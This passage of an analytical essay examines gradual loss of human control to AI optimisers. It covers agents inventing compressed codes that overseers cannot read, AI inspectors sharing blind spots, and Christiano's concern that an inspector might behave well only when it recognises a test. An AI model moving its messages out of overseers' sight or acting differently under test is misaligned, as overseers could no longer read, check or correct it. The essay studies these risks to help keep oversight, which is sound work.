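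Jedlička overstates his case a little, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and international agreements. They expect these to weaken as states automate their police and armies. But he is right that the middle steps aren't automatic. A utility chooses whether to keep its hand-operated breakers, and staff, customers and regulators can influence that choice. He doesn't show that these groups would succeed, or that the public would direct its anger at the systems that matter most.

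### When agents stop using plain language

An overseer who can't follow a plan might still be able to read the messages that produced it. That may be harder with AI agents, which use a language model to plan, act through software tools and respond to the results. Their messages to each other could drift into a form that people can't understand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, lists this among the ways that groups of agents can fail.

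*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced such drift. Two agents had to treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other had the instructions, which changed every round. Each character they sent used up one second of their available time. Some pairs could also discuss their performance between rounds, with no limit on length.

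The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds using three commercial models. The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but often invented codes when they had only 150 and could talk between rounds. One pair used "@L12gA" as an instruction to sound a gentle tone for 12 seconds near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. Average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model trained on English predicts a text, rose from about 320 in the easiest setting to 1,700 in the one that produced codes. Agents could also combine parts of a code into new messages, with some success.

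The agents only had to be brief and had no reason to hide anything. A company that pays for every word its agents exchange would put them under similar pressure. Two weaker models never developed codes of their own, but in some games one of them partly learned a stronger model's code by reading earlier rounds.

The result has limits. Most games with the tight budget failed, even when agents could talk between rounds. The researchers argue that most people would struggle to decode the messages without time and context, but high perplexity isn't evidence of this, because an ordinary product code would also have high perplexity. An overseer with a record of the discussions between rounds would probably know what much of the code meant.

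People could find it harder to join a conversation between AI systems than to read one. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a communication game. Pairs of people and pairs of AI models each became briefer and more accurate as they settled on shared wording, but mixed pairs of a person and a model didn't. Prompting the models to write more like people made their messages as long as people's, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate.

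Models can also invent codes on request. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models, when told to, developed protocols that outside observers found hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) studies whether models can encode any content compactly in a form that other models can read.

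A company can resist this drift by requiring a fixed message format or a plain-English copy of every message. If agents for several depots bargain over loading bays, for example, the company could test whether the copies are complete by giving them to a separate program and checking whether it produces the same bookings. If it often doesn't, the copies leave out something that affects the decision. This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies because, as Reid and colleagues point out, their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

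### Governing what nobody understands

Nobody understands an entire supply chain either. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas. No one directs all of them, yet people govern the system reasonably well. A poor harvest raises the price, so buyers use less and growers plant more. Food-safety rules forbid certain harms whatever their cause, and a customer who dislikes the coffee can go elsewhere.

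I think the comparison with the coffee trade refutes the simple claim that people can't control what they don't understand. But each part of the trade has somebody who understands it and can refuse to continue. A warehouse optimiser may replace hundreds of these people's judgements at once. Kulveit and colleagues would add that customers can influence the trade because they have money, and that most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Industries can also use their power against the people who are supposed to govern them, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

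Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that algorithms adjust to people's behaviour much as markets do, but that people often can't see it happening. When American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, people could see the pattern on a map and campaign against it. If a lender scores people partly on their phones' average battery level, those it rejects may never find out what they have in common. A village that always gets its parcels last might not be able to see the pattern either. Publishing delivery times by area would reveal it without anyone having to explain the routes.

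People might also keep control of a system's goals and let the software decide how to meet them, as a passenger gives a taxi driver an address and leaves the route to the driver. This works well for much of logistics, where late parcels, injuries and power cuts are easy to count, but less well for the goals Christiano worries about, which nobody knows how to measure.

People who control each system's goal may still not control the result, because societies can drift even while every system follows its instructions. If 50 haulage firms each tell their software to keep fewer idle lorries, and all of them succeed, the firms could have no lorries to spare when a flood closes the railway. No firm would have set its own goal wrongly, and only a body with authority over all 50, such as a regulator that requires a reserve, could correct the problem.

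### Using AI to inspect AI

AI could help overseers by reading a year of dispatches overnight or searching for a constraint that somebody forgot to write. But the 2024 essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure* warns that software can make the world legible to another program but not to the person in charge. Christiano argues that whatever polices misbehaving systems has to understand something that those systems don't. If the systems can outthink people, the policing has to be automated too, and the same training pressures could corrupt the automated police.

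How much this matters depends on what the inspecting program reports. People don't need to trust it if it provides a proof that a small program can check. If it reports that the optimiser sends vans down an unsalted road on icy mornings, staff can go and look. A report that everything is fine is harder to check, because a thorough inspector and a useless one could both produce it.

A second inspecting program may add less than it seems to. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that agents built alike can all fail on the same unusual case, which an operator can mistake for agreement. The same applies when one language model judges another's work. Suppose each of two inspectors misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults will get past both. But if similar training makes both miss the same 8 per cent, just over 8 per cent will get past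 both.

A company would learn more by combining a language model with a conventional simulation, or with drivers who know the roads. It can also test the inspector by planting faults, but only of kinds that people can think of. Christiano also warns that choosing systems because they seem trustworthy favours those that are best at seeming trustworthy, and a very capable inspector might behave well only when it recognised a test. I think the shared blind spots are the more pressing worry for today's optimisers.

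### What would change people's minds

Much of the disagreement is about time. People keep control if they can notice and correct a harm before they lose the alternative they would need. They notice a late parcel within a day, but a profession may take decades to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI and how much money it spends without supervision. A single grid operator or warehouse could run a yearly drill to record how long its staff can keep going without the optimiser. If that time fell from a week to an hour while every ordinary measure of performance improved, I would take the argument much more seriously. A company could also put a small, harmless error into the optimiser's objective at a few depots without telling the staff there. If they found it within weeks, that would count against the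 argument.

People also disagree about whether competition leaves room for spare capacity. If a haulage firm earns 3 dollars on every 100 dollars of sales and spends 1 of them on drills and spare vans, it makes a third less profit than a rival that doesn't. For a firm earning 30 dollars, the same spending would cut profit by only about 3 percent. Rules that bind every firm in a country, like those for grid reserves, remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that industries differ. Researchers could follow similar firms for ten years and compare those that keep a manual fallback with those that don't. If the cautious firms lost customers, or their owners forced them to cut the fallback, that would support the view that competition squeezes out spare capacity. If insurers charged the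 cautious firms less, or rivals copied them after an outage, that would suggest caution can pay for itself.

It is also unclear whether failures will stay local. Southwest's failure stayed within one airline, and AWS's was mostly over within a day. If a warehouse can't recover and goes out of business, its rivals can take the orders, but most cities have only one grid. The risk of a wider failure grows if many companies rely on the same model or cloud provider. Investigators could record how often one fault stops several unconnected companies at once, and whether recovery is taking longer. Christiano's picture of many systems failing together would look much more realistic if a bad update halted railways and warehouses in several countries and staff couldn't restart them, and less realistic if companies with different software carried on and took over the urgent work. Regulators could learn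 some of this sooner through a joint drill in which several companies lose the same supplier on the same day.
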